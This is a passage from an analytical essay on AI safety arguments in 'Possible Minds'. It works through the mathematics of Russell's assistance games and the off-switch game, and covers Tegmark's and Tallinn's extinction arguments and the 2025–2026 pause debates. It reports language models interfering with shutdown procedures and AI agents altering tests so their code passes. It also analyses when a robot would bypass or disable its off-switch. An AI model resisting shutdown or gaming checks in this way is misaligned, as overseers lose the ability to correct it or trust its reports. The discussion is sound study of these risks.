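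Russell was right that the date was uncertain, and if anything he underestimated how quickly the field would move. In 2016 he wrote that there were "probably decades in which to plan" for superintelligence, which few researchers would now say with confidence. But the asteroid comparison doesn't answer a stronger version of Ng's objection. Astronomers know what an asteroid is and can calculate its path, whereas safety researchers in 2016 did not know what kind of machine they would have to make safe, and they risked spending years on a solution for one that nobody would build. This has turned out to be a problem for Russell's own proposal.

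### Paper clips and staples

Russell wants to define a problem such that people will be happy with any machine that solves it, however well it does so. One definition he rejects has the machine maximise the total reward that a person periodically gives it. This fails because the best solution is to take control of the person and force them to give the largest possible rewards. He proposes instead that the machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do.

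*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a game, usually called CIRL. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it, and inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour the rewards that would explain it. Inverse reinforcement learning alone would not be enough, because a robot that watches people make coffee should not end up wanting coffee itself. In CIRL, a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. Both therefore gain when the human teaches and the robot learns.

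In Russell's example, Harriet collects paper clips and staples. If she has p paper clips and s staples, her happiness is θp + (1 − θ)s, where θ measures how much she prefers paper clips. Her true θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Robby, the robot, starts by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Harriet makes either two paper clips, two staples or one of each while Robby watches. Robby then makes either ninety paper clips, ninety staples or fifty of each.

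Robby does best by acting on m, his average estimate of θ. He values ninety paper clips at 90m, ninety staples at 90(1 − m) and fifty of each at 50. So he should make fifty of each if m lies between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise ninety of whichever item she seems to prefer.

Harriet should make one paperclip and one staple, even though she likes staples better. If she makes two staples and Robby assumes that she is simply making what she likes best, he learns only that θ is below 0.5. His average estimate becomes 0.25, so he values ninety staples at 67.5 and makes them. Their true value to Harriet is 0.51 × 90 = 45.9, while fifty of each would have given her 0.49 × 50 + 0.51 × 50 = 50. Making one of each loses her 0.02 at first, because it is worth 1 to her and two staples are worth 1.02, but it gains her 4.1 when Robby takes his turn.

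We can calculate when Harriet should make one of each. Two staples from her and ninety from Robby are worth 92(1 − θ) to her. One of each from her and fifty of each from Robby are worth 51, whatever θ is. These values are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The same calculation for paper clips, 92θ = 51, gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Harriet should make one of each when θ is between these two values. A person who made only what she liked best would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

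Robby can do this calculation too. If he sees one of each, he concludes that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, so his average estimate of θ is 0.5 and he makes fifty of each. If he sees two staples, his average estimate falls to about 0.22 and he makes ninety staples. Each player's strategy is now the best reply to the other's.

Averaged over every possible θ, teaching adds little in this example. With no demonstration, Robby would make fifty of each, worth 50 to Harriet. If she shows him what she likes best, his output is worth 67.5 on average, and if she chooses her demonstration to teach him, it is worth about 67.8. Nearly all the benefit comes from the robot's learning, and Harriet's choice to teach matters mainly when she values the two items almost equally, as when θ is 0.49.

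Teaching matters more in harder problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person who steers a robot around a grid where some places are worth more than others. A simulated expert goes straight to the best place and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. A simulated teacher also visits other valuable places. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did significantly better after watching the teacher. This result is mathematical, and real people may teach badly. The solution also assumes that the two players have agreed on their strategies in advance, which the researchers admit is infeasible in practice. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much more efficient way to compute solutions and applied it to larger problems, where teaching behaviour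 also appeared.

### The off-switch game

Russell's essay mentions only briefly that CIRL can also solve the off-switch problem. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives the details. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human it does not know. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

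Neth (2025) retells an example from Russell's later book in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. An assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice, and as far as he knows, its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. The average is 10, so if he has to decide alone, he should book. If he asks, Alice agrees when the value is positive, which has a 60 per cent chance and gives an average of 30. She refuses when it is negative, which has a 40 per cent chance and gives 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 over booking without asking comes entirely from the bad bookings that Alice prevents.

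The benefit of asking shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, a gain of half a point. If he knows the value exactly, he gains nothing by asking.

So far Alice has always chosen correctly. Suppose instead she is wrong in a fraction e of cases, whatever the stakes. In the first example, asking is then worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e, because each mistake either rejects a good hotel or accepts a bad one. This is more than 10 if she is wrong less than about 31 per cent of the time. For the more confident Rob, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, which is more than 40 only if she is wrong less than about 1.2 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain the hotel is good should act without asking her if she ever makes a mistake.

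Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. If the human always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also give a formula for a human who makes mistakes, on the assumption that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

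Here Δ is the robot's gain from waiting. E[π′] measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the true value of the action, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she presses the switch at random, E[π′] is zero and her decision carries no information about the action's value. The robot then gains nothing by waiting, and it usually loses unless μ is zero.

Sometimes this is what we want. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the child should not be able to switch the car off. But the same calculation would lead an overconfident machine to override competent adults too. Designers cannot avoid this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In the researchers' simulations, the machine was most valuable when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence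 justified, and extra uncertainty did more damage when the machine had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also reports that a useful robot needs a fine balance in its level of uncertainty.

### Reading people who make mistakes

A robot in one of these games has to infer what people want from what they do, although they often act against their own wishes. Russell points out that one of two chess players usually loses, but not on purpose. Griffiths devotes "The Artificial Use of Human Beings" to this problem. He imagines a household assistant that sees its owner enjoy dessert most and plans meals of nothing else. Later it learns that the owner wants protein, complains about having little free time, and spends much of that time on the dog, so it starts looking for recipes that use dog meat.

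The assistant needs a generative model, a theory of how wants produce behaviour, to infer what people want from what they do. Economists often assume that people choose whatever serves them best, a theory that applies to any situation but is inaccurate. Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky described the shortcuts people use. For example, we judge how likely an event is by how easily we can remember one, so we overestimate the risk of terrorism. Their account is more accurate, but it is hard to know which shortcut someone will use in a new situation.

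Griffiths wants to combine the two through bounded optimality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. Someone who buys a toothbrush without reading all four thousand listings on Amazon does not have irrational tastes, because finding a better toothbrush would not be worth the extra time and effort.

A system's model of people can change what it concludes about them. Griffiths gives the example of a superintelligent system that mistakes the lack of a cancer cure for a lack of interest in finding one. Suppose the system starts with even odds that people care. If it assumes that people who cared would have succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the probability that they care falls to about 1 per cent after they fail. If it knows that even people who cared would have failed 95 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to about 49 per cent.

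This is a reason to want better psychology, but it also shows how much the robot's conclusions depend on its assumptions about people. A man who eats cake every night may value cake above his health, or may wish he could stop. The robot can watch him for years without learning which is true, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. It could ask him, but then it would need a theory of when people answer honestly. In the CIRL simulations, the robot learned best when it assumed that people were fairly but not perfectly rational. Griffiths's programme could improve such assumptions, but the robot would still need them.

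Dragan adds that people also respond to the robot. Many robots predict a pedestrian's path as if the person were a rolling ball, which fails when the person turns. A car that guards against everything other drivers might do will get stuck, because every move looks too risky. A good driver knows that edging forward changes what the others do. Dragan therefore wants robots to take into account what people believe about them, and to move in ways that reveal what they are doing. For instance, a robot carrying a heavy load might exaggerate its effort. Alice also needs to understand what Rob is about to do if she is to use the off-switch sensibly.

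Dragan would also have a robot treat its written instructions, or reward function, as evidence of what its designer wanted, allow for mistakes and ask questions. She does not think this settles whose wishes count. A car has passengers, a designer and other people on the road, and AI research can provide ways to combine their values but cannot determine which should prevail. Russell agrees that the conflict is unsolved, and suggests that machines might ignore the preferences of people who enjoy the suffering of others. That exception is a moral judgement, though one most readers will approve of. The designer has to add it, since the machine could not have learned it simply by serving everyone's preferences.

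### Objections to the off-switch result

Ryan Carey objected that the robot's own program may contain errors, which is exactly when people need the switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. That robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it always prefers the risky action, whatever the human recommends. One time in twenty, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

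Adding an off-switch that the robot can choose to obey does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. Carey then considers a switch that overrides the robot's choice, which lets the human order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. This also fails if the robot can find a way around the switch. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". Russell has since acknowledged part of this difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says that the guarantee of benefit from CIRL needs assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs, but a designer who has made an unnoticed mistake cannot check whether those assumptions hold.

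The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that also funded Carey's work, calls a related objection the *Problem of fully updated deference*. If the machine defers because people have information it lacks, it could do even better by observing them until it has learned all it can from them. It would then have no reason to defer. Russell answers that the machine "may never achieve complete certainty". However, the hotel example shows that deference can fail well before the machine is certain if people sometimes make mistakes.

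This would do little harm if the machine had learned what people want. The danger is a machine that is unsure only about the wrong questions. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that intends to cover the universe in paper clips of humanity's favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. Asking people would improve its guess about the colour but not change its plan. MIRI's objection is strongest when combined with Carey's, because uncertainty protects people only if the possibilities the machine considers include something close to the truth.

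Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, found another exception in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where they studied cases in which the machine knows things that the human does not. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files that suits either an old or a new version of the user's operating system. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it has, and only the user knows which version she runs. All four combinations are equally likely. The old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new, and the new code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old.

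If the assistant always asks, the user has to answer without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, because she now knows that any question is about the new code. The best assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user. Giving the human more information can even make the best assistant defer less often.

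This example shows that serving people well and always leaving them in control are different aims, although the original game made them look the same. It does not show that such a machine would be dangerous, because the user benefits. A designer who cares most about control would have to accept the lower score.

Neth questions the assumption that a machine will always value what it could learn by asking. The proof relies on a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating takes too much computation in many large problems, so a real machine will approximate it and may have reason to doubt its own future reasoning. A cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may also avoid information that could mislead it. Even an ideal machine may mishear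 "no" as "yes". Neth's more basic doubt is that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility.

These objections don't refute the theorem, but they show that its conditions are hard to meet. The machine must be uncertain in the right way, people must use the switch competently and know enough about what the machine plans to do, and asking them must have no downside. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already pointed out that the result may fail if the robot can learn about people's preferences from other sources, because it may then disable its switch, study those preferences and decide for itself. In his essay, Russell calls the result at least one case of a "provably beneficial" system, which is accurate if the case is understood as a simplified model rather than the real world.

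### *Human Compatible* and today's models

Russell expanded the essay into a book for general readers, *Human Compatible*, which Viking published in October 2019 and which presents the three principles. He and his colleagues now call CIRL games "assistance games", and have extended the games to people who do not know their own preferences and to robots that serve several people. How to weigh one person's interests against another's remains an open question, as does how to stop a machine from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. When Russell gave the 2021 Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of radio talks, Prospect (2021) described him as one of the most prominent voices on AI safety from inside the field.

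In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) thought it likely that within ten years researchers would turn from systems built almost wholly on deep learning back to ones with explicit logic and probabilities. He also thought it "overly optimistic" to suggest that more data and computing power would be enough for general-purpose AI. The ten years are not over, but so far developers have gone the other way, and most of the progress has come from larger language models with more training. Assistance games are much easier to apply to a machine with explicit beliefs about θ than to a network of many billions of weights.

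Companies train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to produce answers people like. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Developers also train the model on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming problems. The comparisons borrow Russell's idea of learning preferences from people, but companies then train the model against a fixed score, which is the approach he wanted to replace. In his design, the machine would keep learning what its user wants while it works, and would act cautiously until it knew. Today's models ask questions because training encouraged it, and no theorem guarantees that they will ask when it matters.

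Russell's prediction that machines would learn a great deal about human preferences from books and films long before they became superintelligent has held up well. He joked that the domestic robot industry would go out of business the first time a robot cooked the family cat because it didn't understand the cat's sentimental value. Any current language model can explain why a robot shouldn't do this, so the simplest form of the Midas problem, in which the machine doesn't know what people care about, has become less pressing.

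Knowing what people want, however, has not been enough to make AI systems do it. Developers and outside testers regularly find AI agents that cheat on their tasks, for example by altering the tests meant to check a program instead of fixing the program. Rates vary greatly between models. Some of the same models can correctly describe what the user wanted, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Training rewarded high scores, and cheating sometimes earned them. This is good evidence for Russell's claim that fixed objectives go wrong, though it points to the training process more than to a badly worded instruction. Human ratings can have a similar effect. Garber and colleagues cite work showing that if raters see only part of what a model does, training can favour answers that look good and hide their flaws.

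The evidence on shutdown is weaker. In experiments since 2025, some language models have interfered with a shutdown procedure to finish a task, and how often they did so depended on the model and the wording of its instructions. Nobody had deliberately given them a survival instinct, so these results count against LeCun's reassurance. But the results do not show that the models worked out Omohundro's argument for themselves, because a model often rewarded for finishing tasks may push past any obstacle, including a shutdown command, without a general plan to preserve itself.

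The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the behaviour is a habit, more training might remove it. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training from human feedback, has argued hopefully that willingness to accept correction could become stable if developers reward deference and penalise avoiding shutdown. Russell's method would instead make a machine defer because it has reason to. Companies have mostly relied on training, which they can apply to the models they have, although it doesn't prove that a model will defer.

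Russell has increasingly turned to politics as well as mathematics. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In his 2019 essay, he asked AI researchers to change the definition of their field but said little about what governments should do if researchers did not.

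## Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn on the risk of human extinction

In 2014 the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, chiefly AI. Tegmark and Tallinn share Russell's worry about machines with the wrong objective, and in their 2019 essays in *Possible Minds* they consider what would happen to humanity if such a machine were far more capable than people. Neither man called for a halt to AI development in his essay, but both have since come to want one, at least for the most powerful systems.

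### Tegmark on making ourselves obsolete

Tegmark begins "Let's Aspire to More Than Making Ourselves Obsolete" by describing intelligence in terms of physics, as information processing by moving particles, whereas many people think of it as something mysterious that only living things can have. He adds that no law of physics prevents anyone from arranging particles to process information better than a brain does. According to Axios' *Life's third act* (2017), he defines life just as broadly, as any information-processing system that copies itself and carries the plans for its own hardware. This definition covers bacteria and might one day cover machines.

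The physics shows only that such machines are possible. Tegmark takes the date from a survey in which AI researchers gave better than even odds of human-level AI by 2040–50. He then says the date hardly matters, because thirty years and three hundred are much the same in the history of the universe. But the difference matters to a government deciding what to do this year, and his own call for urgent research depends on the shorter estimate.

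Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. A superintelligence is therefore better at achieving its goals than we are at achieving ours, and he concludes that it will win if its goals conflict with ours. It needs no malice to do so, just as people can flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam without having anything against ants.

The same definition doesn't specify the machine's goals, so Tegmark rejects the idea that we could build something cleverer than ourselves and let it work out what is right. He doesn't think obedience would be enough either. He compares a perfectly obedient superintelligence to Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, because it would carry out its owner's wishes whatever they were. He therefore worries about Wiener's ruler, who could own such a machine, as well as about the genie.

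Tegmark thinks people will build AGI despite the risk, because they want money, knowledge and longer lives. He offers several reasons why researchers avoid discussing the consequences. Their salaries may depend on not seeing a problem. Evolution also gave people a strong fear of visible dangers but not of abstract ones, such as nuclear weapons in 1930, when nobody could have shown the public a film of a nuclear explosion. People also avoid thinking about threats they believe they can't affect. These reasons could explain why researchers ignore a real danger, but they are not evidence that the danger is real, because a researcher who has considered the risk and thinks it small will be just as quiet.

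Tegmark's remedy starts with imagining a future worth having. He told Science Friday that he asks students where they want to be in ten years, and would be upset if one replied that she might be in a cancer ward. He thinks most films about the future give that sort of answer. His hope depends on people doing the work. In Massive Science's *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish*, he compares AI to an exam, which nobody can expect to pass without studying, rather than to the sunrise, which comes whatever we do.

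Tegmark recommends the principles that AI researchers adopted at a 2017 conference his institute organised in Asilomar, California. They include avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons, sharing the wealth from AI and funding safety research. He wants researchers to learn how to make machines understand, adopt and keep our goals before AGI arrives. He calls this safety engineering and compares it to the way NASA worked through everything that could go wrong with a moon landing. But NASA could test its engines, and it had no commercial competitors willing to skip testing. Tegmark recognises the problem of competition. He describes an arms race as a Nash equilibrium, in which no party gains by changing course alone, but he doesn't explain how AI developers could get out of one.

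### Tallinn and the dissidents

Tallinn grew up under Soviet rule. In "Dissident Messages" he recalls how Estonian dissidents insisted for half a century that the occupation was illegitimate and must end, though they suffered greatly for it. Artists and writers took up the message in the 1980s, followed by Party members, who often diluted it to a suggestion that it might make sense in the long term to delegate some local matters. The undiluted message prevailed, and Estonia regained its independence in 1991.

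The second message of the title is that continued progress in AI could start "a runaway process that will likely kill everyone" unless people make a great effort to avoid it. Tallinn learned this from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn came across an online essay in 2007 that predicted human civilisation would end in less than thirty years. He and Yudkowsky talked for four hours in a Californian restaurant in March 2009. Tallinn then tried to interest his colleagues at Skype in the idea, but failed.

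Tallinn was surprised to find that the warning was almost as old as computer science. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Tallinn also counts half a dozen hints of it in Wiener's book, though he recognises that Wiener wrote mostly about harm to society.

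Good is an awkward choice of dissident because his paper opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He did come round to Tallinn's view, and by 1998 he suspected that "extinction" would have been a better word than "survival". The line from Turing to Yudkowsky shows that the worry came from people who knew about computers, though it doesn't show that they were right.

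The comparison with Estonia has the same weakness. The occupation was a visible fact, whereas the second message is a forecast. Many dissidents have been wrong, but we tend to remember those who were right. Tallinn even considers it hedging to say that AI disasters are improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. Some people who say this may be protecting their careers, as the cautious Party members were, but the comparison does not account for others who may simply think that disaster is improbable.

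Tallinn asks readers to imagine that they are on a plane about to take off and hear that 40 per cent of experts believe there is a bomb on board. The figure comes from a survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers called the risks of highly advanced AI an important problem, or one of the most important in their field. Researchers can consider those risks important without believing that AI will cause a catastrophe. But a much smaller percentage would still justify getting off the plane, and it would make Tallinn's point if avoiding the risks of AI were as easy.

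### The intelligence explosion

"Runaway process" refers to an argument that neither essay spells out. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpasses people at every such task can design a better machine, which can design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. In a TED talk transcribed in *Speaker:Max Tegmark*, Tegmark calls it a controversial possibility in which AI improves much faster than it would through human research, which usually takes years.

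Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Suppose researchers need 12 months to double a system's ability, the system then takes over the research, and each doubling also doubles its research speed. If every doubling takes the same amount of work, the next ones need six months, then three, and the total stays under 24 months however many doublings there are. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, every one needs 12 months and growth is exponential. If each takes three times as much, the first three need 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though the system keeps improving.

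Experiments and factories can also slow research. If six of the first twelve months are spent waiting for results that no amount of intelligence can speed up, the first three doublings take 12, 9 and 7.5 months, and no later doubling takes less than six. Progress would still be extremely fast, but people would have time to notice it.

Tallinn discussed this in late April 2026, when Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, interviewed him for the podcast Manifold. Tallinn described AI that writes the code for training its successors and helps to design their chips, and said that a process that feeds back into its own speed grows exponentially. This is right if problems get harder at the same rate as the researchers get better, but nobody has shown that they will. He also expects that an AI might eventually improve itself inside a data centre without waiting for new chips. Even people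 who are alarmed remain very uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not.

A rapid intelligence explosion could have very different outcomes for people. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) imagines an android that redesigns itself into a superintelligence and then coexists peacefully with the rest of the planet. Bess adds that it could just as well turn out malicious or benevolent, or could ignore us, though Tallinn thinks that being ignored would be fatal.

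### Extinction as a side effect

Tallinn calls superintelligent AI an environmental risk because people, unlike computers, die within minutes without air at roughly room temperature, at a pressure of about 100 kilopascals and with enough oxygen. He expects that such a machine would give high priority to efficient computation, for which Earth is probably not ideal, and that it might cool the planet for that purpose. Borrowing a comparison from Yudkowsky, he likens arguing about AI and unemployment to asking how a collision with the Moon would affect trade.

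The idea of cooling has some basis in physics. A computer must use at least kT ln 2 of energy to erase one bit, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum is about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 20 °C and about a third of that at −173 °C, so a colder machine could in principle do nearly three times as much with the same energy. But present chips use far more than the minimum and give off heat, so a planet covered with data centres might well get hotter before it got colder. Tallinn's argument doesn't depend on the direction, since either change would kill us if it were large enough.

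Tallinn's own essay raises a more serious difficulty. He argues that people should stop fighting over small gains because almost all the matter and energy a civilisation could use lies in deep space. A superintelligence could draw the same conclusion and leave Earth alone. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so the machine would give up very little by sparing it. But a machine that cared nothing for people would have no reason to give up even that much, and because it would start on Earth, it would need local energy and materials before it could reach any others.

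Tallinn often says that people don't trade with ants or rabbits, and that AI will likewise have no need of us. Another objection to this, from silverjaanus in *11.1 What Is The Machine Mind*, is that a superintelligence would surely be curious, and that a curious mind prefers a universe with life in it. This might save some life, but it is less comforting for eight billion people. Biologists are fascinated by ants, but engineers still flood anthills, and a curious machine might be satisfied with a few specimens.

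### What the essays assume

Tegmark and Tallinn argue well that machines could surpass people. Anyone who doubts it has to explain why the brain, a physical object made by evolution without foresight, should be the best possible arrangement of matter. Tallinn adds that evolution took longer to get cells to stick together than to get from animals to humans, and that the width of the birth canal limited the size of our heads. Progress since 2019 has made their conclusion much harder to doubt.

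Tegmark's conclusion that the more intelligent side must prevail is weaker, because he gets it from a definition. A much better chess player can still lose when playing without a queen and both rooks. In a conflict with AI, humanity would start with control of the power stations, the factories and the armies, and in 2026 AI still needs people to run all of them. But Tallinn told Hsu that we may hand these things over ourselves. He imagines an AI company that replaces its staff one by one, ending with its chief executive, while the work goes on as before. As the economy comes to serve machines, data centres outbid farms for land, and people who no longer earn anything may starve. In this account, the obsolescence mentioned in Tegmark's title leads to extinction, and no sudden intelligence explosion is necessary.

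Governments could prevent much of this with taxes and planning laws. Pinker calls such forecasts technological determinism, and Tallinn partly agrees. He says economic pressure will produce this outcome unless people counteract it, and he cites human cloning as a technology that companies could have sold but society decided not to develop.

Neither essay argues for the premise that a superintelligence would have harmful goals. In an earlier talk on Edge, Tallinn conceded that technology has mostly been good for people because the market rewards products that serve them. He expects this to fail if an army develops the technology or once it is powerful enough, though he doesn't say how powerful that is. The AI agents that cheat on their tasks show that commercial training leaves faults even in products that customers pay for. These faults fall far short of indifference to human life, and the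 case for expecting such indifference rests on Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives.

Tegmark writes only that extinction could happen, which needs less support than Tallinn's "likely". If disaster requires five things to go wrong and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five is about 33 per cent. Tallinn could reply that there are many routes to disaster and that safety requires people to block them all. Both arguments are reasonable, and nothing in the essays helps a reader choose between them.

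In the Edge talk, Tallinn described a better way to handle such a question. His model for research on existential risk is LA-602, a report in which Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. (He places the report six months before the first nuclear test. It is dated August 1946, a year after the test, but the physicists had done the main calculations before the test.) In 2025 Tegmark and three of his students proposed an equivalent number for AI, the Compton constant, named after Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who had considered the nuclear question. It is the probability that a race to AGI ends with people losing control of Earth, and Tegmark put it above 90 per cent. His figure depends much more on assumptions than the 1940s calculations did, because those physicists could use measured rates of nuclear reactions and no one has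 comparable measurements for a superintelligence.

### Money and safety

Tallinn has given much of his fortune to groups that study existential risk, including the Future of Life Institute and MIRI, and he co-founded a research centre on the subject at Cambridge University. He has also invested in the companies that he worries about. He was an early investor in DeepMind, and according to *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026), he led the $124 million round that financed Anthropic in 2021. His stake in Anthropic is reportedly worth about $18 billion.

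He told Hsu that he turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because it would have conflicted with his work at the institute. He does not think he can make any AI company do what it doesn't want to do. He admitted that safety research has often helped make AI more capable, and that it is easier to be sure of having an effect than of having a good one. By his rough estimate, the world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and less than $1 billion on safety.

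These interests complicate the claim in Tallinn's essay that people who deny the risk often have financial motives. He now thinks money can also favour admitting it. He told Hsu that skilled researchers take the danger seriously, so a company whose leader dismisses it has more trouble hiring them.

Tallinn has grown more confident that AGI is coming as the field has advanced. In the July 2019 Palladium interview *"We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power"*, he said he was truly uncertain whether deep learning could lead to AGI. He vouched for the safety staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, and wanted governments to prepare to regulate computing power, though not necessarily to do so yet. By April 2026 he expected AGI within years rather than decades. He avoids giving a probability of disaster because he fears it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he said that if he stopped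 working on the problem "we are probably like 80, 80% doomed or something".

### The public statements

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked every laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed it and founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. Tallinn told Hsu that the organisers chose a fixed period partly to make it obvious that no pause would happen unless governments intervened.

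In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed this one. Tallinn's second message had finally reached the people in charge, but the statement did not commit them to any action.

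The institute was also behind the superintelligence statement that Russell signed in October 2025. Instead of a six-month pause, the statement proposed that development wait for scientific agreement and public support. Developers would have to make their case first, as drug companies do. Critics can fairly object that nobody has defined superintelligence precisely enough for an inspector to recognise it in training, and that scientists might never agree. A supporter would answer that building it without their agreement would be reckless.

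### Pacing or stopping

In early December 2026 Tallinn went further, telling the BBC that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if AI does not stay under human control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He called for a halt to training new models, while people keep using the existing ones, because AI is already helping to build more AI and "that process needs to stop". This is the feedback that Good described.

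The heads of the laboratories had by then accepted part of his diagnosis. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed him. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, partly to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). He opposes a general pause, but his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would let governments block risky training. It also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

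Tallinn had told Hsu that a company that slows down alone only drops out of the race. The first estimates of the effect of Anthropic's delay support him. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei wants laws for much the same reason, but he and Tallinn disagree about what the laws should do. Amodei would let training continue under supervision, while Tallinn does not trust anyone to supervise it yet.

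Any limit also needs something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that a laboratory can make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. Perplexity also misses what a model learns from later training on tasks such as programming. OpenAI's o3 was slightly worse than its GPT-4.5 at predicting text but better at difficult reasoning. Kaplan fears that a limit on prediction alone would push companies towards more later training, which he thinks may be the riskier kind.

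Tallinn suggested limiting computing power in 2019. Chips and electricity are hard to hide, and he thought satellites could help to monitor them. But Dina also reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, the threshold at which California's law on frontier AI begins to apply. A limit at that threshold would have missed most of the models that Tallinn wants to stop. A complete halt would be easier to check, because inspectors would only have to find out whether any large-scale training was happening.

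Some critics see all these proposals as an attempt by the biggest companies to protect their lead. A halt that left existing models on sale would protect Anthropic from new competitors, but the company would also lose the future products that investors are paying for. Tallinn would lose a great deal of money if his proposals were adopted.

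## Steven Pinker on why intelligence does not bring a will to power

Tegmark and Tallinn expect a machine far cleverer than people to win any conflict with them. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, asks why there should be a conflict. His essay, "Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas", is the book's most direct argument against existential risk from AI. It also discusses censorship and surveillance at length, because Pinker thinks people who fear AI make the same mistake as those who feared George Orwell's telescreens. In his view, both groups imagine what a machine could do and forget the laws and habits of the society that uses it.

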